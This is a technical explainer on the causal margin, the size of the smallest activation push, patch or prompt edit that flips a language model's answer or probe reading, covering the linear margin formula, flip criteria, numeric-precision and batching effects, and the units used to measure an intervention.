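# Measuring the smallest intervention that flips a language model's internal state or answer

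## What the smallest flipping intervention measures

A language model computes many intermediate numbers as it produces each piece of its answer, and anyone with full access to the model can change those numbers while it runs. Some of these changes alter the answer. The causal margin is the size of the smallest change that does so, out of a stated set of allowed changes. It measures how far the model was from answering differently on that prompt. The same measurement works for an internal state, such as whether the intermediate numbers represent a sentence as true or false.

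The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the shortest vector that, when added to a picture's pixels, makes the classifier mislabel it. For every picture they tried, they found one too faint to notice. Later researchers, including Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) in *DeepFool*, measured robustness to such "adversarial examples" by the distance from a picture to the decision boundary, the surface where two labels tie.

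### From tokens to the answer gap

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes up four tokens in one Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions but never later ones, and a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately.

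The layers pass information to each other through what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An experimenter can easily intervene by adding another vector, because it has the same form as a layer's own contribution and the later layers process it in the same way.

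After the last layer, the unembedding turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs again.

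The answer gap, *g*, is the logit of the model's current answer minus the logit of its nearest rival. The softmax normalizes both by the same total, so the gap also equals the difference between their log-probabilities. With a gap of 2.0, the answer is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the rival, or 88% against 12% if no other answer has any probability. At a gap of zero the two are equally probable, and below zero the rival is more probable. Many papers call this gap the "margin" or "logit margin", which can be confused with the causal margin, the size of an intervention.

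### Pushes, patches and changed prompts

A push adds a vector to an activation, and the vector's direction and length can be chosen separately. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the pushed activation as **h** + α**v**, where **h** is the original activation, **v** gives the direction and the number α sets the strength. Their **v** is a steering vector, which is built to represent a concept. They run the model on prompts that show the concept and prompts that do not, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only one pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. A push can also use a random direction, or whichever direction changes the answer fastest.

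A patch replaces an activation with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. In their demonstration, a single replacement at layer 20 changed "Rome" to "Paris". Like a push, a patch has a length, which is the distance between the old activation and the new one. Its size can also be measured by the number of activations or components the experimenter replaces.

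The third option is to edit the prompt instead of intervening inside the model. An edit also causes large changes in activations, often at many positions at once. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that one mistyped character rotated the activation at its own position by 43° to 56° on average but barely changed the activation's length.

### The definition and its five choices

Let *D* be the set of allowed changes and let size(*d*) be the size of a change *d* in some unit. The causal margin is then

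**M = the minimum of size(*d*) over all *d* in *D* for which the changed run meets the flip criterion.**

If nothing in *D* causes the flip, there is no finite margin for that set. The size of any flipping change found by a search is only an upper bound on *M*, because the search may have missed a smaller one.

The size of the smallest flipping intervention depends on five choices the definition leaves open: what counts as a flip, where to intervene, which changes to allow, what unit to measure them in, and which prompt to use.

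A flip is a change from one side of a stated criterion to the other. The criterion may apply to the model's top answer or to a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from activations. For example, *RAPTOR* (2026) computes the weakest push that brings a probe to a chosen probability. The treatment of ties also matters, because exact ties between two answers are common when a model computes with 16-bit numbers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does not count them as flips.

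The site of an intervention is the layer, token position and component where it takes place. Activations differ greatly in length between sites. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the average activation for a concept in Llama-3.1-8B has a length of 0.7 at the first layer and 93.1 at the last. In Qwen3-8B, the lengths are 10.5 and 1,452.6. A push of length 4 would be more than five times as long as the average activation at Llama's first layer, but less than 0.3% as long as the one at Qwen's last layer.

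Adding changes to the allowed set *D* can only lower the minimum or leave it the same. The margin over all directions therefore never exceeds the margin along one steering vector at the same site, and two studies may report very different margins because they searched different sets.

The raw length of an intervention can change even when the network's behaviour does not. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) points out that in a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant changes the distances to the decision boundary but leaves every classification the same. One remedy is to state the size of the intervention as a fraction of the activation's length, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does, though it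 notes that steering research still customarily uses raw units.

Each prompt produces its own activations, so a causal margin is specific to one prompt. Describing a model requires the spread of margins across many prompts.

### The linear case

For most models nobody can compute *M* exactly, but there is a simple case in which the answer fits on one line, and it guides nearly all of the practical methods. Suppose that the answer gap responds to a push in a straight line. Let **w** be the gradient of the gap at the site, the vector that records how fast the gap rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. One backward pass through the network computes it. After a push **d** the gap is

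*g* + **w**·**d**,

and the flip lies where this reaches zero, at **w**·**d** = −*g*. The dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so a push that closes the gap must satisfy |**w**||**d**| ≥ *g*. Its length is therefore at least *g*/|**w**|. A push straight against the gradient attains exactly that length, which makes −**w**/|**w**| the worst-case direction and gives

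**M = *g*/|w|.**

Now let the experimenter fix a direction beforehand, a vector **u** of length 1 that lowers the gap. A push of length *t* along **u** leaves a gap of *g* − *t*|**w**·**u**|, and this reaches zero at

***t* = *g*/|w·u|.**

The second distance is the first divided by the cosine of the angle between **u** and the worst-case direction. At 60° it is twice as long. At a right angle, no push along **u** reaches the boundary, and if **u** raises the gap, pushing along it leads away from the boundary. Both formulas give the distance to a tie, so a flip requires a slightly larger push.

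Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the first formula for linear image classifiers, and Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, apply it at hidden layers, taking the gradient at the relevant layer. When there are several possible answers, one has to compute the distance for each rival separately, because the rival with the second-highest logit may not be the closest. For example, a rival 2.0 logits behind with a gradient of length 0.5 is 4 units away, while a rival 3.0 logits behind with a gradient of length 1.0 is 3 units away. It also helps to choose the rival before pushing. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) does this because a gap that switches rivals along the way has kinks, where the gradient is undefined.

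In an invented example, the answer gap is 2.0, the gradient has length 0.5, the activation has length 100, the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and no other rival is closer. The worst-case push has a length of 2.0/0.5 = 4, or 4% of the activation's length. Spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates, that is about 0.06 per coordinate, compared with a typical activation value of about 1.6. Along a direction 60° away from the worst case, the push would have to be 8. A random direction at this width usually has a cosine of only about 1/64 with the gradient, so the formula gives a push of roughly 256, which is more than twice the length of the activation and too far for the straight-line approximation to be trusted.

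If the mistyped character turns an activation of length 100 by 43° to 56°, it moves the activation by 73 to 94 units, about twenty times the worst-case push in the example. Such a long displacement may still leave the answer unchanged if little of it lies along the gradient. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the puzzle that two rewordings can both shift a model's activations a long way while only one changes the answer.

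### Why the output probability is a different quantity

Output probabilities alone don't determine how large an intervention is needed to flip the answer. In the linear formula, the causal margin also depends on the length of the gradient. In the first example, the model gives its answer 88% and the rival 12%, and the margin is 4. A second prompt with the same gap of 2.0, and so the same two probabilities, but a gradient of length 0.1 has a margin of 20. A third prompt, with a gap of 1.0 and a gradient of length 0.05, also has a margin of 20, so flipping its answer takes a push five times as long as in the first example, even though its answer leads by only 73% to 27%.

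Gradients can differ in this way because the later layers determine how much of a change at the site reaches the output. If the answer depends mainly on information stored at other token positions, the activation at this one can move a lot before the gap changes much. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, also objected that a larger gap between logits does not have to mean a larger distance, in response to image researchers who had used the gap as a stand-in for distance.

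The gap is still informative. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B discuss a health-financing policy under greedy decoding. While the model was producing selected tokens, they pushed the residual stream at layer 27 by between 0.1% and 100% of the activation's length. Where the answer gap was small, the text departed from the original within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). Where the gap was large, it did so in none of 2,560 trials. However, those pushes followed only random directions and differences between prompt variants, so the result does not rule out a short flipping push in an untested direction. The researchers also pushed along the gradient of the gap. At the same positions and strengths, pushes that lowered the gap changed the text in 43.3% of trials, and pushes that raised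 it did so in 2.5%. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai treat the raw gap as a warning sign and say that it is not a calibrated distance to the boundary.

Dividing by the gradient does not always give a better measure. Hu and colleagues tested the linear account on rewordings of multiple-choice questions. They recorded how far each rewording moved the activation at the last prompt token, halfway through the layers of Qwen3-32B, and used the gradient there to predict whether the model would stop choosing the correct answer. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped case ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where guessing scores 0.5. The linear prediction scored 0.683, while the plain answer gap, which uses no information about the rewording, scored 0.869. The linear formula rarely predicted a flip, even when one occurred.

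The calculation probably went wrong in two ways. A rewording changes the activations at many positions, but the calculation followed only one. About thirty nonlinear layers also lay between the site and the output, so a gradient taken at the starting point may be a poor guide to the effect of displacements as large as those caused by rewordings. The estimate *g*/|**w**| can therefore be too high or too low. On an activation plateau, a range of small pushes over which later layers hardly respond, the gradient is small and the boundary looks farther away than it may be. The formula is more reliable close to the output, since only a normalisation step and the linear unembedding remain after the last layer.

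## Deciding what counts as a flip

The linear formula gives the distance to a tie between two tokens. But changing the top token doesn't always change the answer, and the answer can change several sentences after the token an experimenter is measuring. Researchers therefore use several flip criteria. The more demanding ones come closer to what a user would notice, but they take more resources and add noise.

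### Four criteria for a changed answer

A change in the top token at one position is the easiest criterion to check, because each trial push takes one forward pass and nobody has to interpret any text. But that token may not show which answer the model is giving. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a scorer that reads only the first token records as answer A. In other replies, the first token is not an option letter.

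How often a token flip matters depends on the task. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, bf16 and fp16, which round slightly differently. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote exactly the same tokens in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs had the same test outcome 97.6% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changing the format switched the model's final answer between right and wrong on 19% of prompts.

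In a forced choice, the experimenter names two answers in advance, such as "Yes" and "No", and records a flip when the gap between their logits changes sign. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) scores steering by this gap, with and without the push. The check takes no more compute than reading the top token. Because the gap varies continuously, it also shows how close a failed push came to a flip and gives a search a gradient to follow. But it doesn't measure anything outside the two options. If "Yes" has a probability of 2% and "No" has 1%, a push can reverse their order while the model still refuses to answer.

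A flip in a forced choice may also fail to carry over to free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested this for three behaviours. For sycophancy, the average score of the free text was 2.29 with no push, 1.35 with a push away from the behaviour and 2.77 with a push towards it. For refusal, the push away lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but the push towards it also lowered the score, to 2.51. For hallucination, both pushes raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

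Free text has no single answer token, so deciding whether the answer changed takes a judgment. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Each trial push then requires generating a whole reply and calling the judge. The margin also depends on the judge's instructions and on the score that counts as a change.

Judging becomes unreliable when an intervention breaks the text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. At one setting, an automatic check gave a score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. A judge that decides what counts as a flip therefore needs a separate category for invalid text. *How Far Can You Steer?* discarded 12 of its 288 matched sets of outputs because at least one output in each had not ended by the 4,096-token limit.

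The last criterion is a change in the rate of a behaviour over many prompts, for example a rise of 20 percentage points in refusals. It suits questions about deployment, but it gives one threshold for the whole set of prompts, so it doesn't show how large an intervention each prompt needs. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the rate can stay the same while many answers change.

This criterion also takes the most compute, because small sets of prompts give noisy rates. With 100 prompts and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) at first saw no loss of accuracy from their training method on 160 questions. On the full set of 1,319, accuracy was 33.06%, compared with 35.94% after ordinary fine-tuning. They compared the two models question by question, which removes the noise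 from differences in question difficulty.

### Flips of an internal state

The usual criterion for an internal state is a probe. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with a weight vector **ω**, adds a constant, and treats the result *s* as the log-odds that the property is present. Its boundary is at *s* = 0, where the probability is 50%. The shortest push across that boundary runs along **ω** and has length |*s*|/|**ω**|. This is the earlier formula *g*/|**w**| with the probe's output in place of the answer gap, and it is exact here because no nonlinear layers lie between the activation and the probe.

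*RAPTOR* uses a more general rule, which it takes from an earlier method called GCAV. To raise the probe's probability to a target *p*, the push needs a length of

**(log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *s*) / |ω|,**

or zero if the probability is already high enough. The targets in *RAPTOR* were 0.9999 for adding a concept and 0.0001 for removing it, both far beyond the boundary. Suppose that the weight vector has length 0.5 and *s* is −3, a probability of about 5%. A push of 6 then reaches the boundary, but reaching 0.9999 takes a push of 24.4. Two studies with the same probe could report margins that differ by a factor of four because one of them asked for near-certainty.

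The rule reached its target in every run, across eight combinations of dataset and direction and 12,160 pairs of layer and prompt. The median push length in each combination was between 3.57 and 12.38, and the longest single push was 249. The success rate mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the formula solves for the push that gives the probe its target value, regardless of how the later layers respond.

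The generated text followed less reliably. In one printed example, steering towards hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." In movie reviews, steering raised the average strength of the target sentiment only from 1.74 to 2.88, as judged by a language model on a scale from 1 to 10. That average covers the 160 of 300 cases in which every method compared produced valid text.

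A probe can detect a behaviour even if shifting activations along its direction doesn't change that behaviour, because it is trained only to separate two groups of activations. Later layers may respond to a different direction or use the same information from another token position. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, 2026) describes a probe that perfectly separated real entities from invented ones, but whose direction lay about 83° from the one that made the model refuse. For output format, however, a single direction both detected and flipped the behaviour.

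*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that have a large effect on later layers. This raised the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely partly on directions that have little effect on the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for changing it, even when pushes along the two directions had equal side effects.

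A study that uses a probe should therefore report both the smallest push that changes the sign of the probe's output and the smallest push that changes the model's answer. Neither measurement shows whether the edit reached the state that later computation uses, so the study needs separate tests for that.

### The resolution limit

Any criterion based on logits has a smallest change it can detect. Models commonly run in bf16, which keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 8/128 = 0.0625 apart. The gap is 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64. Slightly different logits for two tokens can therefore round to the same value.

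*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found these exact ties at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps, with a range of 0.15% to 6.21% depending on the model and text. At a tie, the software picks a token by some convention, such as vocabulary order. The recorded gap and any margin calculated from it are zero, even if a more precise calculation would show a clear preference.

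The wider study measured how often a model's top token changes when someone compresses or perturbs the model. Felicio used nine methods to make 802 altered copies of 19 open models, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The methods included rounding weights to fewer bits, removing weights or whole layers, and adding random noise. Felicio then ran each copy and its original on the same text, so that both predicted every token from the same preceding words. The flip rate is the share of positions at which their top tokens differed.

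Felicio compared this rate with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. If one token loses 3 percentage points and others gain them, the total variation is 0.03. The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 across the copies, and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. So when the average total variation is 0.02, roughly 2% of top tokens change.

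The ratio between the flip rate and total variation need not be near one. If a token's probability drops from 90% to 60%, the total variation is 0.3, but the token is still the most likely one, so there is no flip. In a later test on three new models, 37 of 38 copies made with real compression software stayed within the expected range, but one model's median ratio on computer code fell to about 0.91. The flip rate also doesn't measure how much each flip matters. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B changed nearly the same share of tokens, yet one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

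#### Predicting the flip rate from the answer gaps

The answer gaps and how far they move also give an estimate of the flip rate. Let ρ be the density of gaps at zero, meaning the share of positions per nat of gap just above a tie. A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms, which the answer gap uses.

Suppose that a disturbance moves every gap by the same amount *a*, half of them up and half down. An upward move cannot cause a flip. A downward move flips every gap smaller than *a*, and if the density is constant near zero, those gaps make up a share ρ*a* of all positions. Only half of them move downward, so the flip rate is ρ*a*/2. Averaging over moves of different sizes gives

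**flip rate ≈ ρ × (mean absolute shift of the gap) / 2.**

With a density of 0.1 per nat and a mean shift of 0.2 nats, the result is 0.1 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.01, or 1% of positions. This density is realistic, since Felicio measured 0.097 for Gemma-3-4B.

The approximation assumes that shifts go up and down equally often, that their size does not depend on the gap, and that they are small compared with the spread of gaps. It also counts only flips in which the top two tokens trade places. These assumptions held fairly well for compression. About half of the shifts at small gaps were downward, and swaps between the top two tokens made up a median of 87% of flips. For each body of text, the median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09.

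The first assumption fails when an experimenter designs a push to lower the gap. If every gap falls by 0.2 nats, the division by two no longer applies and 2% of positions flip. The formula therefore describes undirected disturbances, such as compression or rounding, and would underestimate the effect of such a targeted push.

The same reasoning helps explain the ratio of 1.05. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, a small shift in the gap changes each probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that shift. If gaps are evenly spread, the average change is also ρ times the mean shift, divided by two, so total variation equals the flip rate. In real models, gaps are more common near zero than further out, which raises the ratio, but probability changes in other tokens lower it by a similar amount.

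### Flips caused by rounding and batch size

Rounding can change a model's answer even without an intervention. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order often depends on the batch size, the number of requests the hardware processes together.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts even though decoding was greedy. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", which is almost the same answer in different tokens. When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

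Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how batching affects single next-token predictions. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32,640 predictions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token 320 times in bf16, 45 times in fp16 and never in fp32, a 32-bit format. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the flips, not random variation between runs.

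Small flip rates per token add up over a long answer. When the same researchers had a fine-tuned version of the model write out solutions to maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of processors as well as the batch size. More than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

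An experimenter can also miss the problem by happening to test a batch size or text length that doesn't show it. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed none of the gaps for texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54% of the gaps, while a batch of 32 changed none. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tried one prompt in four kinds of batch, and only a batch of 8 changed the text. A reported flip rate therefore means little without the batch size and text length.

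This noise limits how small a causal margin we can measure reliably. In the bf16 test with batches of 32, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were no larger than 0.375. In the invented example with a gradient of length 0.5, a worst-case push of 0.75 shifts the gap by 0.375. If that example had the same amount of noise, a measured margin below 0.75 could be an artifact of the batch size.

### Practical rules

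Computing the gap in higher precision removes most exact ties. The method that needs the least compute is to run only the final unembedding in fp32, as Felicio did before analysing any gaps. Du and colleagues did this only at steps where the gap was below 0.001. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs between bf16 and fp16 by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. It did not help at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from the earlier layers dominated. Running the whole model in fp32 is safer for very small gaps, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and time.

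The pushed and unpushed runs should also use the same batch size and text length. Rerunning the unpushed prompt in a few different batches shows how much the gap varies without a push, and a flip is convincing only if the push moves the gap past zero by more than that variation. Another option is software that adds numbers in a fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for one such system.

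If the model draws each token at random according to its probability, a single changed answer is not evidence of a flip. The experimenter has to repeat the runs with and without the push and compare how often each answer appears. With a logit gap of 0.2, the two answers have probabilities of about 55% and 45%, and that lead takes around 400 samples to exceed two standard errors. If the answer is a single token, reading the logits gives the same information in one pass. For longer answers, Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average over several sampled runs with error bars.

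Prompts that start at an exact tie should be counted separately, because their recorded margin of zero lowers the average margin and may come only from rounding. Rescoring them in fp32 will usually give a nonzero margin, and any that remain tied should be left out of the average.

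## Choosing the unit in which the intervention is measured

Which intervention counts as the smallest can depend on the unit. The shortest vector that flips an answer when added to an activation may not be the one that rotates the activation least or changes the output least.

### Why a steering coefficient is not a size

Steering papers usually report the coefficient α by which they multiply a stored steering vector **v**. The length of the vector added to the model's activations is |α||**v**|, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine it. Suppose two labs store vectors with the same direction, one of length 2 and the other of length 20. To add a vector of length 4, the first lab needs a coefficient of 2 and the second a coefficient of 0.2. The longer stored vector looks ten times as efficient, although both labs made the same change to the model.

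A stored vector's length depends partly on how consistent its training examples are. The vector is an average of many activation differences, and those that point in different directions partly cancel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose training differences agree in direction. A low coefficient may therefore reflect a longer vector, a better direction or both.

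Scaling the vector to length 1 still doesn't make coefficients comparable between models, because activation lengths differ widely, and this can produce false trends. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the same coefficient moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. Larger models appeared easier to steer with raw coefficients, a fixed layer and the probability of the target's first token as the score. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend, so the unit was only part of the problem. With comparable pushes, the estimated effect still rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but the 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.73).

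### Six units for one push

The earlier example had a worst-case push **d** of length *L* = 4 and an activation **h** of length *A* = 100. Suppose **d** and **h** are at right angles. The natural change *N* is the distance between the activations that two ordinary prompts produce at the same site. The covariance matrix **C** records how much ordinary activations at that site vary in each direction. A token has probability *p* before the push and *q* after it.

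| Unit | Formula | Size of the example push |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | *L* | 4 |
| Length relative to the activation | *L*/*A* | 4% |
| Angle of rotation | angle between **h** and **h** + **d** | 2.3° |
| Natural changes | *L*/*N* | 2 |
| Standard deviations (Mahalanobis distance) | √(**d**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**d**) | 4 |
| Disturbance of the output | sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens | 0.33 nats |

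These figures assume a natural change of 2, a standard deviation of 1 along the push with no correlation to other directions, and no probability on any token except the two answers.

Euclidean length needs no reference data, and the linear formula *g*/|**w**| uses it, but it is hard to compare between sites and models.

Dividing by the activation's length removes much of that difference, but the result depends on which activation's length is used. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides by the average length at the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length at each token. The token's own length is safer because the first tokens of a prompt can have far longer activations than the rest. In a Qwen model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found an average length of about 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the generated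 text, so a push of 1,000 is about 63% of the prompt average and 119% of the generated-text average.

Relative length also works for edits that don't add a fixed vector, such as rotations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides the distance between the old and new activations by the old activation's length, whatever operation produced the change.

A push that is small relative to the activation can still be large compared with the changes that ordinary prompts produce. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that takes images and text, activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the average differences between emotional and neutral examples had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation would have been roughly seven times as long as these differences. This is the reason for measuring a push in natural changes, the differences in activation between one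 ordinary input and another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured the change between matched correct and shuffled prompts and found median lengths of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. Its steering vectors were tens of times longer.

However, the natural change *N* depends on the pair of prompts. Two prompts that differ in one word may give a much smaller *N* than two on unrelated subjects. *N* can also be small because the relevant information is at another token position, in which case any push at this site looks large relative to *N*.

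The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the standard deviation is 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another, uncorrelated direction, a push of 4 is 1 standard deviation along the first and 8 along the second. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) use this distance to limit steering. They collect activations from prompts that show a behaviour, find the distance from the mean within which 95% of them lie, and choose the strongest push that keeps the new activation within that distance. They measure how far the activation ends up from the mean rather than the size of the push, so a long push could carry an activation from one side of the mean to the other and leave its distance unchanged.

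Estimating **C** is difficult because, for an activation of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries and no inverse unless the sample contains more than 4,096 activations. Vogels and colleagues first reduce the activations to the few directions in which they vary most. A push entirely outside those directions then has a measured size of zero.

An intervention that is small when measured in natural changes or standard deviations may still produce an activation that no prompt could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering vector, the probability that the steered activation exactly matches any other prompt's activation is zero.

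The last unit in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. It captures side effects that the other units miss, but the total divergence is poor for comparing flips. If only two answers have any probability, every push that moves them from 88% and 12% to a tie has a divergence of 0.33 nats, whatever its length. Researchers therefore often use the off-target divergence, which leaves out the tokens the push is meant to affect and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. For a flip of an internal state, even a long push may have a divergence near zero, because the probe can change sign without the next token changing.

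### Turning an activation and lengthening it

A push generally changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the running example, the length rises only from 100 to 100.08, so the angle and the push's relative length give nearly the same information. The two measures differ more as the push grows. A push of 100 at right angles to an activation of length 100 turns it by 45°, a push of 200 by 63° and a push of 400 by 76°, and no push at right angles can turn it by a full 90°. A push along the activation changes its length without turning it, so an angle alone can miss a large intervention.

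Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the two effects separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the original activations, on copies rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one sentiment dataset, accuracy was 92.5% with the original activations, 92.4% with the rescaled copies and 53.4% with the lengths alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes trained on length alone were between 45% and 58% accurate, and guessing gives about 50%. For these concepts, nearly all the information a linear probe can use is in the activation's direction.

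They then compared six steering methods. One adds the same push everywhere, and another does the same and then restores the original length. A third chooses a separate push for each token so that every activation reaches a target cosine γ with the concept direction. The other three rotate the activation: by a fixed angle, to the target γ, or to the target γ followed by multiplying its length by a factor β. If *c* is the original cosine, a push along the concept direction reaches the target when its signed length is

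***A* × (γ√(1 − *c*²)/√(1 − γ²) − *c*).**

If an activation has length 100 and starts at right angles to the concept direction, raising its cosine similarity with that direction to 0.1 takes a push of about 10 along it, and raising it to 0.7 takes a push of about 98.

The length of the activations mattered most for strong rotations. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to ordinary text. At γ = 0.7 with the original length preserved, average perplexity was 151.8 times that of the unsteered model. Making the activations 20% longer reduced this to 83.5 times, though the model was still badly damaged. Scores on the steering tasks varied by no more than 2.5 percentage points across the tested lengths. At γ = 0.1, perplexity was 1.10 times that of the unsteered model without lengthening and 1.12 times with it. The experiments covered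 only one layer per model, three quarters of the way through.

#### The part played by normalisation layers

Most current models normalise an activation before each attention or MLP step. Typically they divide it by the root mean square of its entries, and some also subtract the mean first. Making an activation 20% longer without changing its direction therefore leaves the input to the next step practically unchanged.

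The length still matters because the step adds its output to the original, unnormalised activation. A later layer that adds a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an activation of length 100 by 5.7°, but one of length 120 by only 4.8°. In a model that normalises only before each step and before the unembedding, multiplying the length of the activations at every position by 1.2 has the same effect on the output as dividing every later layer's contribution by 1.2. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a small change discarded by the normalisation is still carried forward in the unnormalised activation.

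This explains how length can affect the output without carrying concept information. It may also help explain the lower perplexity, if later layers respond badly to a strongly rotated activation and lengthening the activation weakens that response. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize instead that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. Length cannot fully explain the damage, because restoring the original length after a fixed push made little difference in their tests.

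### Measuring a push by its effect on the output

Measuring disturbance after each trial push doesn't reveal which push would disturb the output least. FishBack estimates this from the model's own derivatives. Let **J** be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how the final activation responds to small changes at the site. Let **H** be the Fisher information of the next-token distribution, which describes how quickly the probabilities change as the final activation moves. It is the covariance of the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The two combine into the pulled-back Fisher metric, **G** = **J**ᵀ**HJ**, and for a small push

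**KL divergence ≈ ½ **d**ᵀ**Gd**.**

Now suppose that a push must raise some concept score by an amount *k*. If **q** is the gradient of that score at the site, the push has to satisfy **q**·**d** = *k*. Minimising the divergence under this condition requires **Gd** to be parallel to **q**, which gives

**d = *k* G⁻¹q / (q·G⁻¹q).**

If every direction disturbed the output equally, **G** would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and this would be a push along **q** of length *k*/|**q**|. That length is given by the earlier formula *g*/|**w**|, with the concept score in place of the answer gap.

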